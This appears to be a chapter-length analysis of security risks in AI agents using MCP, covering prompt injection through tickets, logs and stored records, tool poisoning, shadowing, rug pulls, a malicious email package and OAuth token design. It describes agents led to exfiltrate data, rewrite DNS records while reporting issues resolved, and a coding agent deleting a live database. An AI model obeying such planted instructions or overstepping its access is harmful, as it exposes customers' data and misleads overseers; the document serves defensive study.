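Tenet's tests are harder to classify because accounts of them differ. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors "in controlled testing", but it also reports confirmed execution at organisations that include Fortune 500 companies. SC Media goes further, reporting that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* counts over 100 "real-world targets". If these accounts are right, assistants at real companies ran code from outside researchers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via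 New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable public key, which a stranger could use to send them a fake error. It is unclear from this count how many of them let an AI assistant read their errors.

Help Net Security ties each of the dangerous combinations of capabilities that Noma describes to what it calls a real incident. One is ForcedLeak, in which instructions entered through a web form were stored in a Salesforce customer record, and data was sent out in the address of an image. The article names no company that lost data this way. Two other incidents on the list had different causes. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved, and someone used a malicious pull request to put destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding extension itself, rather than into the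 data its tools fetch.

The absence of known thefts is hard to interpret. Companies may be missing them, because the retailer's logs would show ten ordinary lookups and an ordinary email, and the first sign of trouble might be a customer asking how a stranger got her address. Or criminals may have easier ways to steal data. The companies that publish these demonstrations sell protection against such attacks, so their wording calls for caution. But Supabase accepted that the attack could happen, and Sentry changed its product after Tenet's report.

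### Changing records instead of stealing them

Some attacks do their damage inside the company's systems and don't need to send data out. In Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an agent replaced every email address in a customer table with a version encrypted with the attacker's key. It used the database's own encryption function, so the attacker needed no malware. A retailer in this position could no longer email its customers, and the attacker could demand money for the key.

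Tenet presented another example, called Ghostjacking, in August 2026. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, runs a firewall that blocks suspicious requests and logs them word for word. An attacker sends a request containing instructions, which the firewall correctly blocks and logs. An analyst at a company that uses the firewall later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. As Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* explains, the agent then changes the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic, to point to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved.

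Tenet used a similar method on Datadog, a monitoring service, planting a fake urgent alert by using a key that many websites publish. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

Ordinary bugs, which developers can fix, can make such attacks worse. The security company Cyata found three in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server failed to confine itself to the repository specified in its settings, so an attacker could put instructions in a project's README file and get an assistant to delete or overwrite files anywhere on the user's computer. Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*. The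 user in the GitHub demonstration had not limited the assistant to one repository, and his account gave it access to his private repositories as well as the public one.

Tools that can change state or data are very common. Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky capabilities, and Help Net Security reports that this one was the most frequent.

### Instructions that wait in stored records

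An attacker doesn't have to be present when the attack happens. Trend Micro observes that text planted in a database row does nothing until an agent reads it. That could be months later, and the agent could be one the attacker has never heard of.

The man with the toaster could type his instructions into the address field of his customer account instead of opening a ticket. Every assistant that later opened his customer record would read them. A support employee's assistant might ignore them or lack the tool they call for, but a finance manager's assistant might open the same record a month later with permission to issue refunds. The attacker can't choose which assistant reads the text, but the longer it stays in the record, the more likely it is that one with wider permissions will read it.

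The attack can also spread through what an assistant writes. Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not carry out, an attack in which someone takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a feature request. A product manager answers it with an automatic reply through MCP. Without the manager's knowledge, the request makes the model add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to what looks like an internal page. The next day an engineer, who has no particular reason to suspect a comment in the company's own system, clicks the link and the page installs malware.

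The target in that scenario is a person, but the comments could also contain instructions for the AI assistants of everyone who works on those issues. In its Ghostjacking research, Tenet passed an attack from one AI to another. Seer, Sentry's own AI for analysing errors, read a fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted that conclusion and ran the code. Tenet also found that an attacker could leave instructions in an agent's memory and configuration, where they would remain even if the original log entry were deleted.

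This makes it harder to judge a text by its author. The retailer might reasonably decide that its assistant may follow instructions in internal documents but never those in tickets. Then an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints and saves the summary as an internal document. If the summary repeats the man's paragraph about the ten customer records, `search_documents` will return that paragraph as if a colleague had written it. The office server, which previously held only text from employees, now meets all three conditions for data theft by itself.

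## How can a tool server mislead the model that uses it?

In the GitHub, Supabase and Atlassian attacks, an outsider wrote the instructions and a legitimate server passed them to the model. A server's own developer can mislead the model more directly, because the model also reads the tool descriptions and the developer can write anything in them.

Suppose the retailer connects a fourth server, from a small software firm, so that its support staff can track late parcels without emailing couriers. The server offers one tool, `track_parcel`, which takes a parcel number and an optional note and returns the parcel's location. The firm may be dishonest, or an attacker may have taken over its developer's account.

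### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's description or schema. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025).

The description of `track_parcel` might begin with an accurate sentence about tracking parcels. Further down, it might contain an instruction to first fetch the customer's full record with `get_customer` and include it in the note, supposedly because the courier needs it. When an employee asks where a parcel is, the model looks up the customer, calls `track_parcel` with the record in the note, and passes on the location it gets back. The model receives the whole description, but the employee sees only the tool's name, perhaps a one-line summary, and a correct answer.

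The software firm now has that record. `track_parcel` appears only to read information, but its arguments go to an outside company, so it can also send data out.

Invariant Labs tested the technique on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers and accepts text as a third argument. The tool's description included instructions to copy two files from the user's computer into that argument and to keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic. The model sent both files: a private key for logging in to other machines, and Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains their credentials.

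Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog shortened the arguments, and even the expanded view left out the key, so the user approved what looked like an addition. Invariant Labs don't say how many times they tried the attack. Later benchmarks found that models differ widely in how often they obey such descriptions.

A host can at least tell a model to ignore any instructions in a support ticket, but it can't do this for tool descriptions, because they are supposed to contain instructions. For example, the definition of `read_ticket` includes an instruction to use the tool before answering a customer, and the retailer wants the model to follow it.

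### Changing how the model uses another server's tool

A poisoned tool description can change how the model uses other tools. For example, the description of `track_parcel` could claim that the mail system has a fault, so `send_email` must send every message to a certain address, which will forward it. When an employee asks the assistant to write to a supplier, the model calls `send_email` with the attacker's address, even if it never calls `track_parcel`.

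A malicious server can change how a model uses a trusted server's tools, which Invariant Labs call shadowing. They connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server offering a bogus tool for adding numbers. Cursor then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the change appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call.

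The model reads the descriptions of a trusted tool and a tool from another server in the same context. Nothing limits a description to its own tool, so the other server's description can change how the model uses the trusted one. The user sees the trusted tool doing what he asked for, and a later investigation will find only calls to the trusted server in the log.

### Influence before the first call

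In *Jumping the line*, also from April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits explains that tool descriptions can affect everything the model does as soon as the host adds them to the context, before anyone has used or approved any of the tools. The company calls this "line jumping" and treats it as the same weakness as tool poisoning.

In an example from Trail of Bits, a tool's description claims that the user's computer runs an unfamiliar operating system, almost identical to Linux, where every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix actually lets every account on the computer read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other applications that Trail of Bits tested followed the instruction when they used other tools.

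The malicious server appears idle to the user. If the host shows an approval prompt, the prompt is for a command that a different tool will run. The user can see the prefix there, but people often turn to an assistant for commands they don't know well, and such a user could easily mistake the prefix for a technical requirement.

Under MCP's safety principles, the host should get the user's consent before it invokes a tool, but not before the model reads the tool's description. Checking each call therefore can't undo the effect that a connected server's descriptions have already had on the model. Some of the damage might not involve a call. Trail of Bits suggests that a description could lead a coding assistant to write subtly insecure code or leave warnings out of a security report, though it doesn't test either possibility.

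Hosts that load tool definitions only as the model needs them should be less exposed, because the description of an irrelevant tool may never enter the context. An attacker would then have to make the tool look relevant to common requests.

### A change after approval

The retailer could have read the description of `track_parcel` before connecting the server and found nothing wrong with it. But a server can return a different description for the same tool name the next time the client requests it. Invariant Labs call this a rug pull.

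The employee sees the same tool she has used for months, and she isn't asked to approve the new description unless the host compares it with the old one. The model receives only the new description and has no record of what the administrator approved. A local server's description normally changes through a program update, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time without the retailer installing anything.

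Since July 2026, clients have been able to cache a server's list of tools for a period that the server sets (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A new tool description reaches the model when the host next fetches the list. A long caching period delays an attack made through a new description, but it also delays an honest developer's correction after an attack.

Clients can guard against tool definitions that change after approval by pinning them, which means refusing any that differ from the approved version, but each client's developers decide whether to do this. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a study of the software kits for MCP, finds a broader problem with leaving choices to developers. It reports that the specification makes many rules optional so that different AI applications can use it, and that the resulting kits are easy to misuse in ways that allow silent prompt injection.

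Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a label marking it as read-only. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) points out that the specification requires clients to distrust these annotations unless they trust the server. A host that skipped approval for every tool labelled read-only would let the server decide when the user is asked for approval.

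### Microsoft's invoice scenario

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft Incident Response, which investigates attacks on Microsoft's customers, published an analysis of how such a change could affect a finance department.

In the case Microsoft describes, a finance team builds an AI agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use an MCP server with the list of approved suppliers, a connection to Outlook email, and a third-party MCP server that checks bank details against an outside database. The manager responsible for the service approves the third-party server, but nobody separately reviews its security.

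Later, a developer updates that server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now includes instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the bank check. The stated reason is fraud detection. The company's settings don't require fresh approval for a changed description, so the new one takes effect immediately.

An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent retrieves the invoices, which the analyst has permission to read, and sends the summary to the bank-checking server, which the company has approved. The server replies that the details are valid and forwards the summary to the attacker. The analyst gets a normal answer, and the default settings may not trigger an alert.

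Microsoft lists controls for four stages of the attack, and the company could have noticed something at each:

| Stage | What was there to notice | Why the company might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the server | The description differs from the one the manager approved | The name and summary are unchanged |
| The agent loads the description | Text about a bank check contains orders to collect invoices | The orders look like formatting guidance |
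| The agent calls the tool | A check on one supplier's bank details includes thirty invoices | The call goes to an approved server |
| Someone examines the logs | A question about one supplier led the agent to read thirty invoices | Each system records only its own part |

The third stage seems the most promising because it doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious sentence. Thirty invoices don't belong in a bank check, whatever the reason for including them. One of the alerts Microsoft recommends is triggered when an agent contacts a new outside address. It would probably not help here, because the agent contacts only the approved server, which then forwards the data from its own machines.

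The invoice case is a constructed scenario rather than a documented incident. Microsoft gives no date, victim or technical evidence for it and calls it an attack pattern, while TechRepublic calls it an example. Microsoft does say that techniques of this kind were "observed in 2026" against company agents, and that it isn't disclosing details of affected organisations. It may well have seen real attacks that resemble the invoice case, but no one else can check this from the published account. Microsoft also recommends its own products at every stage.

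### A malicious package: postmark-mcp

The best-documented real case of a malicious MCP server didn't mislead a model. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their applications. In 2025, a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm.

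The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that the first fifteen versions worked properly. The next one, 1.0.16, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025.

The tool's description was accurate as far as the model could tell. An assistant called the tool with the right recipient and text, and the server then added the hidden copy. A user who checked every argument before approving a call would have found nothing wrong, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have sent the same emails. The attack did not involve instructing the model to copy messages to a stranger, although Koi writes as if an AI would obey such an instruction.

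It was an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which someone puts malicious code into software that other people install. A reviewer could have found the line by comparing the two versions, and Koi says its own software flagged the change. MCP matters mainly because an assistant may use such a package many times a day without anyone looking at what the package does.

The number of victims is uncertain, and Koi names no affected company. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth were in active use. Counting each active download as a separate organisation, it estimates that 300 organisations were affected and that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, slightly more than one week at Koi's rate, and many of those may have been automated.

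The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies that people had already installed could keep forwarding email until someone uninstalled them.

### Interactive pages inside the host

Servers can now also show users interactive pages, such as forms or dashboards, through MCP Apps, an official extension to the protocol since January 2026. These pages come with a server's tools, and the host displays them in the conversation. The launch announcement lists Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and an assistant called Goose as the first hosts to support the extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

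The tool's definition names the page, which the host fetches from the server and runs in a sandboxed iframe. There, the page can't read the host's stored data or the rest of its window. The page can act through the host to call the server's tools, post messages in the conversation, open links and add text to the model's context.

This widens the gap between what the user sees and what the model sees. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, a tool's result can contain text for the model and separate data for the page. The retailer's employee might see a map showing a parcel while the model reads a paragraph that never appears on her screen. A developer can also make some tools available only to the page. These tools aren't shown to the model, so it can't detect whether the page misuses them.

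The page also sends the model a report of what the user did. The launch announcement gives the example of a contract viewer in which people approve or flag clauses, and the model receives their decisions as text from the server's page. If `track_parcel` came with a page offering redelivery or a refund, a malicious version could report that the employee had chosen the refund when she had clicked nothing. The model might then use another server's tools to act on that false report.

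The extension's designers planned for hostile servers. *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) makes the sandbox mandatory and requires all messages between page and host to go through a channel that the host can log. Hosts can optionally inspect a page before displaying it and require approval for the tool calls it makes. According to Model Context Protocol's guidance for developers, hosts can therefore show third-party apps safely without fully trusting their developers.

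That argument holds for the host's own window and data, which the sandbox protects, but it is less convincing for the person looking at the page. *The New MCP Specification*, which Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri wrote for the internet security company Akamai, warns of stored cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites. An attacker gets a harmful script into data that an honest server stores, and the script runs when another user's page displays the data. It could then show a fake login form or steal any information on the page. For example, a customer of the retailer might put such a script in the address field of his account. The paper presents these attacks as possibilities and doesn't report a case.

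They also expect the script to send what it steals to the attacker's server. The extension makes that harder because the host blocks connections to any internet domain the server hasn't declared in advance. This is a good defence against a customer who attacks an honest server's page, but it does little against a dishonest server, which can declare the attacker's domain itself.

### The dispute over local servers

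In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software for finding flaws in code, announced what it called a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* blames Anthropic's official software kits. Anthropic replied that the kits were behaving as expected.

To start a local server, the MCP software development kit asks the operating system to run a program with the arguments given in a configuration entry. The client then tries to communicate with the new process. If the program is not an MCP server, the client reports an error, but by then the program has run.

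This does no harm when the person who writes the entry owns the computer. But some web applications let their users add MCP servers through a settings page, and anyone who can reach that page can run any command on the application's machine. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, on the public internet. Its settings page did not require a login. The researchers ran commands on six live services in total and made more than 30 reports to software projects. Their table of catalogued flaws includes ten products, three of which had a fix when OX published.

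OX asked Anthropic to change the kits to run only commands from a preset list, or at least to make developers set an option marked as unsafe before the kits would run others. It mainly argues that developers aren't security engineers, and that thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the danger. The number of separate projects that made the same mistake supports this.

Anthropic responded that this isn't a valid vulnerability because a user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. LangChain, whose widely used software passes commands to the kits, also called the behaviour expected. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its security policy, reasoning that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. Anthropic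 has since updated its policy to urge caution with local servers, but still holds developers responsible for securing their applications.

This function exists to start programs, and no kit can start local servers without it. OX's own research also shows that a list of permitted commands can be bypassed. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had such a list, and OX got around it by using a permitted program's option to run other commands. A stricter list that also fixed the arguments would be harder to evade but would rule out many legitimate servers.

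Anthropic's point about permission applies to a person editing the settings on her own laptop, but not to LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command without anyone asking the machine's owner. OX's proposed warning option would not have fixed LangFlow either, but LangFlow's developers would have had to turn the option on deliberately, which seems worth the small inconvenience.

OX's claim about scale is harder to accept. It cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, but an application is not exposed in this way if it always starts the same server and never takes a command from a user. The six services and the catalogued flaws are much better evidence than the download count.

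The attack on LangFlow works without misleading a model. The attacker enters a command in a form, and the application runs it. A developer can fix the flaw by requiring a login and removing the option to enter a command. Neither step would affect a poisoned tool description, which works through the model's interpretation of text and doesn't require such a bug in the application.

OX's attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, combines the two problems. The victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website. When Windsurf requests the site, it receives different content, with instructions that lead the model to add a local server to the editor's MCP configuration. Windsurf saves the file without showing the user what has changed and immediately runs the command in the new entry. OX describes this as needing no user interaction, although the victim has to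 copy the prompt first. It says that Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are also vulnerable, but that the attack needs some user action in each.

Anthropic's defence depends on the user having a chance to refuse the change, which the user did not get in Windsurf. Even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions, Windsurf could have stopped the attack by requiring the user's approval before starting a new server.

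## Whose identity and permissions does a tool call carry?

When the support assistant looks up a customer, the database behind the customer server usually receives only the credential that the server sends with its request. The database can tell one employee from another, or an employee from an assistant, only if their requests carry different credentials.

### Shared, delegated and agent identities

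The simplest arrangement is a shared service account. The retailer creates an account called `support-mcp`, lets it read every customer record and stores its key on the customer server. The database can enforce the account's permissions, but it can't give a trainee less access than a manager, because both use the same account.

The customer server could make that distinction itself if each employee logs in to it, but even a server that checks authorization can get this wrong. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile (2026)* describes servers that obtain authorization in one legitimate interaction, store it for the whole server and reuse it when a different agent calls.

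In the second arrangement, each employee delegates her own access. An employee called Dana logs in and approves the connection, and the customer server gets a token that represents her. If Dana may see only customers in her region, the same limit applies to her assistant. But a lookup that the model made because of a planted instruction may appear in the log as Dana's. Unless the database also records which application obtained the token, nobody can distinguish that lookup from one she made by hand.

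The third arrangement gives the assistant an identity of its own, which it uses on Dana's behalf. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a working system that does this through token exchange, an extension of OAuth. The assistant first obtains a token for the user, then trades it at the company's login service for a new one that names them both. A token of this kind for the retailer's customer server might contain:

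```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://customers.retailer.example/mcp",
  "scope": "customers:read"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Dana and the actor (`act`) is the assistant. If one agent hands work to another, each exchange adds a layer to `act`, so the token records the whole chain. In the system that Kumar and colleagues describe, an agent never has more access than its user. A database that reads the `act` field could restrict the assistant further by letting Dana, but not her assistant, change a delivery address. Older systems may not support this field.

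After the attack through ticket 4907, in which a customer's complaint led the model to look up ten other customers, the database would hold different evidence in each case:

| Arrangement | What the database can enforce | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account's permissions, the same for all staff | Ten lookups by `support-mcp` |
| Token delegated by the employee | Dana's permissions | Ten lookups by Dana |
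| Agent acting for the employee | Dana's permissions and any extra limits on the assistant | Ten lookups by the assistant for Dana |

### How a client obtains a token

Authorization is optional in MCP. A local server that uses stdio normally takes its credentials from settings on the user's machine. For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out an OAuth flow in which an authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. The MCP server's operator or someone else may run the authorization server.

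1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and gives the address of a metadata document.
2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, then fetches that server's description of itself, including its identifier and the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
3. The client obtains a client ID that the authorization server will recognise, unless it already has one.
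4. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It opens the user's browser at the login page and sends along the hash, the scopes it wants, the address of the MCP server and a redirect address, where the browser should deliver the result.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a one-time authorization code.
6. The client trades the code and the original secret for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

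This use of a secret and its hash is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The code travels through the browser, where someone might intercept it, but a thief can't redeem it without the secret. PKCE is especially important for desktop applications, because they can't reliably protect a permanent password stored on a user's machine.

The model takes no part in the flow and doesn't need to see the token. The client attaches the token to whatever calls the model requests, so an attacker who misleads the model can use Dana's access without stealing the token.

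### One token for one server

The client must name the MCP server in a field called `resource`, both at login and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server records this as the token's audience, and the MCP server must refuse any token with a different audience.

This audience binding protects the retailer against the small software firm that runs `track_parcel`. The firm's server receives a token with every request. If that token also worked at the customer server, the firm could use it to read customer records without having to mislead a model. With audience binding, the customer server rejects the token. The authorization server has to support audience binding, though, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that some don't.

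A developer who wants database requests to carry Dana's identity might forward the token that the client sent, but the specification forbids this. Forwarding works only if either the MCP server or the database skips the audience check and accepts a token meant for the other.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons. If clients hold tokens that the database accepts, they can call it directly and bypass any rate limits or checks on the MCP server. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the database's log may attribute requests to a source other than the MCP server that sent them. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data.

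The MCP server must obtain a separate token for the downstream system instead of forwarding the first one. The database request can still carry Dana's identity, through a second login or a token exchange.

### The consent attack

Many MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. Suppose the retailer's office server connects to a cloud service for email and documents. The cloud service identifies the office server by one fixed client ID, no matter which user or MCP client a request comes from. The office server lets new MCP clients register themselves. When Dana first approves the connection, the cloud service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

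An attacker registers his own client with the office server and gives his own website as the redirect address. He then sends Dana a link that starts a login for that client. When she clicks it, her browser goes to the cloud service, which recognises the office server's client ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The cloud service returns a code to the office server, as it should. The office server then issues its own code and sends it to the redirect address of the client that started the login, which is the attacker's website. He exchanges that code for a token and can use the office server as Dana.

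The weakness is that Dana approved the office server, and the office server treats her approval as covering any client. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the login and knows the secret. A model that resists prompt injection doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't involve a model.

The proxy can prevent this by showing her its own consent page before it sends her to the cloud service. The page must name the client, list the permissions and show the redirect address, and the proxy must store her approval for that client only.

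Servers often lack the checks that would prevent this and similar attacks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 live servers that used OAuth for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. On 114 of them, an anonymous user could register a client with any redirect address, and 72 didn't show users the redirect address before they approved. On 81, an attacker could switch off or weaken PKCE. The researchers did not take over real accounts, but their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

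All 119 servers the researchers tested had at least one flaw, but these servers weren't a random sample. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept only those that advertised open registration and that they could test from outside. They dropped 316 because of strict enterprise access controls. The result is alarming for public servers that anyone may register with, but it provides little evidence about well-guarded company servers.

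### How much a token permits

The fewer scopes a token has, the less damage a thief or a misled model can do with it. The official guidance is to start with a few low-risk scopes and add others when a task needs them. If the assistant calls a tool that its token doesn't cover, the server replies with status 403 and names the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve a wider token. The specification calls this step-up authorization.

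The difficulty arises with the client's first request, when the server should state which scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. The specification's justification is that a general-purpose client can't know what each scope is for, and that the user and the authorization server can still decide what to grant.

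That is reasonable if the list contains only what basic use requires, as the specification says it should. But the same guidance calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. If the ticket server's developer makes that mistake and also leaves the scopes out of the first reply, an assistant that only needs to read tickets will ask for permission to delete them. The guidance warns that people refuse long lists of permissions, but Dana may just as easily click "Allow" to get on with her work.

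Tokens also tend to gain permissions over time. At each step-up, the client should request the new scopes along with all those it requested before, so that earlier work doesn't break. A permission the assistant needed only once therefore remains available unless the client later asks for a narrower token. A planted instruction could also trigger a step-up by getting the model to call a tool outside the token's scopes. Dana would then see an approval request in the middle of a task she had started herself, and might take it for a normal part of that task.

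### Issuers and client documents

The July 2026 specification tightened several of these steps. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the changes all apply established OAuth practice to clients that deal with many servers and authorization servers at once.

A client that uses more than one authorization server is open to a mix-up attack. An attacker who runs one of the servers tricks the client into sending him a code that a legitimate server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client also sends him the secret. To prevent the attack, an authorization server should now include its issuer identifier when it returns a code. The client must compare that identifier with the one it recorded before it opened the browser, and stop if they differ.

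An authorization server that has never advertised this feature may still omit the identifier, and the client then proceeds without the check. The project expects to require the identifier in a later revision. The Model Context Protocol changelog also prohibits clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server with another.

The revision also deprecates the open registration that Zhou and colleagues found easy to abuse, although it still works for now. The preferred replacement is a client ID metadata document, which lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The developer publishes it at a web address that serves as the client's ID. A stranger can't publish a document on another company's domain, and an authorization server can be set to accept clients only from domains it trusts.

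This works less well for applications on a laptop. They usually receive the code at `localhost`, which means "this computer", and the document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on Dana's machine could present the genuine application's document and collect the code, while Dana saw the genuine name on the consent page. The authorization server must therefore show her where the code will go, and should warn her if the only redirect address is on her own machine.

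### Approval by the employer

Consent screens suit a person connecting her own calendar better than they suit a company, because an employee is approving access to her employer's data and has to do it again for every server. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, reports that repeated prompts were a major complaint among companies using MCP.

An extension called enterprise-managed authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider. Dana logs in to the assistant with her work account, and the client requests a short-lived signed statement from the identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* paraphrases the statement as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The client exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, and Dana sees no consent screen. When she leaves the company, an administrator can withdraw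 her access in one place, although a token she already has may work until it expires.

mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) dates the stable version to 18 June 2026 and names Okta as an identity provider that supports it. The scheme works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. Atlassian offered it as a private beta, in which an administrator approves the connection but Atlassian still issues its own tokens with its own scopes. The signed statement's format is still a draft at the body that sets internet standards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

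### Handles in the conversation

The identifiers that have replaced sessions, like the one for a shopping basket, are called state handles. If the retailer's assistant could prepare refunds, a handle might identify a half-finished refund.

Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle is only a string in the conversation. A planted instruction could get the model to reveal Dana's handle to an attacker, or to use one that the attacker supplies. If the server doesn't check who is using a handle, anyone with Dana's could then continue her refund.

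The official guidance forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing the refund under both the handle and the user's ID, which the server takes from the verified token. An attacker who presents Dana's handle with his own token then gets nothing, and Dana's assistant can't open the attacker's refund. Kale's title is accurate only for servers that ignore the rule.

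Tying handles to users doesn't keep the support staff's refunds apart if they all connect with the same key, because the server then has one user ID for everyone. It also doesn't prevent a planted instruction from making Dana's assistant misuse Dana's own handle, because the request still carries Dana's user ID.

### A company with every method at once

Few companies can use one arrangement everywhere. Kumar and colleagues describe an organisation whose teams built dozens of MCP servers within months. Some servers had no authentication because their teams considered them internal, others used one key for all callers, and a few had full OAuth. The organisation had to piece together incompatible logs to find out which employee had used which tool, and had to contact every team to remove a departing employee's access.

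Carelessness explains only part of this. The systems behind the servers also accept different credentials. A data warehouse may accept OAuth tokens, while an older automation tool accepts only a fixed key. One server may also have to serve both people and unattended programs. If Dana asks for a summary of her unread email, the assistant should get access to her mailbox and no other. A program that compiles the team's calendar every night has nobody to log in, so it needs a service account, and it must not be able to obtain a token in an employee's name.

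The organisation put a gateway in front of all its servers. People and programs log in to the gateway, which finds the right credential for each downstream system. A program can never obtain a token that represents a person.

Access is harder to control when an employee needs a system that accepts only a shared account. If the gateway attached the account's key to every call, anyone who could reach the tool could do everything the account can. The gateway therefore first checks whether the employee is allowed to use the account, and logs both names. The downstream system still receives only the account's name, so it can't apply the employee's own limits to individual records, and only the gateway's log shows who was behind a call.

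Kumar and colleagues report no measurements, so their account doesn't show how many improper calls the old system let through or how many the gateway prevents. They found that the standards were mature and that the hard part was persuading every team to give up its own method.

### Counting exposed servers

Four surveys have looked for MCP servers on the public internet. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports the earliest, by the security company Bitsight. The other three are *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, which scans the internet continuously; the study by Zhou and colleagues; and *Exposed by Design* (2026) by Padilla, an independent researcher.

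| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitsight, reported December 2025 | Exposed servers without authorization controls | Roughly 1,000 |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | Services that answered an MCP probe | 12,520 services at 8,758 IP addresses |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Authentication on 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% none, 30.45% OAuth, 29.00% a fixed token or API key |
| Padilla, July 2026 | OAuth on 414 servers that he tested actively | 380 servers (91.8%) without it |

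By 6 May, Censys had counted more than 21,000 MCP servers. Much of the increase may come from finding servers that already existed, because Censys had begun scanning for MCP only on 24 April.

Any remote server that outside staff use has to be reachable, so exposure alone doesn't show missing authentication. Censys's scanner could list what the services offered without logging in, which suggests they weren't enforcing MCP's OAuth flow. But Censys never called a tool, and it notes that some tools may require another credential or do nothing. One server that appeared to expose a company's production database and API keys was probably a decoy set up to attract attackers.

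Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one is better evidence of harm than the thousands of servers in the totals. It was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

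Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that require a fixed key, so it isn't the share of servers that anyone can use. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which covers servers with no authentication and those with a fixed token or key. Differences in how the two studies found their servers may explain the remaining gap.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign that they were deployed without security review, but many may have been short-lived experiments. His count of 687 tools that can run system commands is harder to assess, because Censys had already published the same number for a different category, services that offer control of a machine.

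These surveys cover only servers that outsiders can reach, so they miss those inside company networks, including the kind that Kumar and colleagues' teams left open because they were "internal only". They also can't show how many people share each fixed key. A key identifies its user fairly well when only one developer uses it, but it is in effect a shared service account when forty support staff do.

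### A valid token and the wrong action

Suppose the retailer gets all of this right. Dana's access comes through the identity provider, each token works on only one server and has few scopes, and the logs record both her and the assistant. Then she asks the assistant to handle ticket 4907, and the model requests the records of ten other customers.

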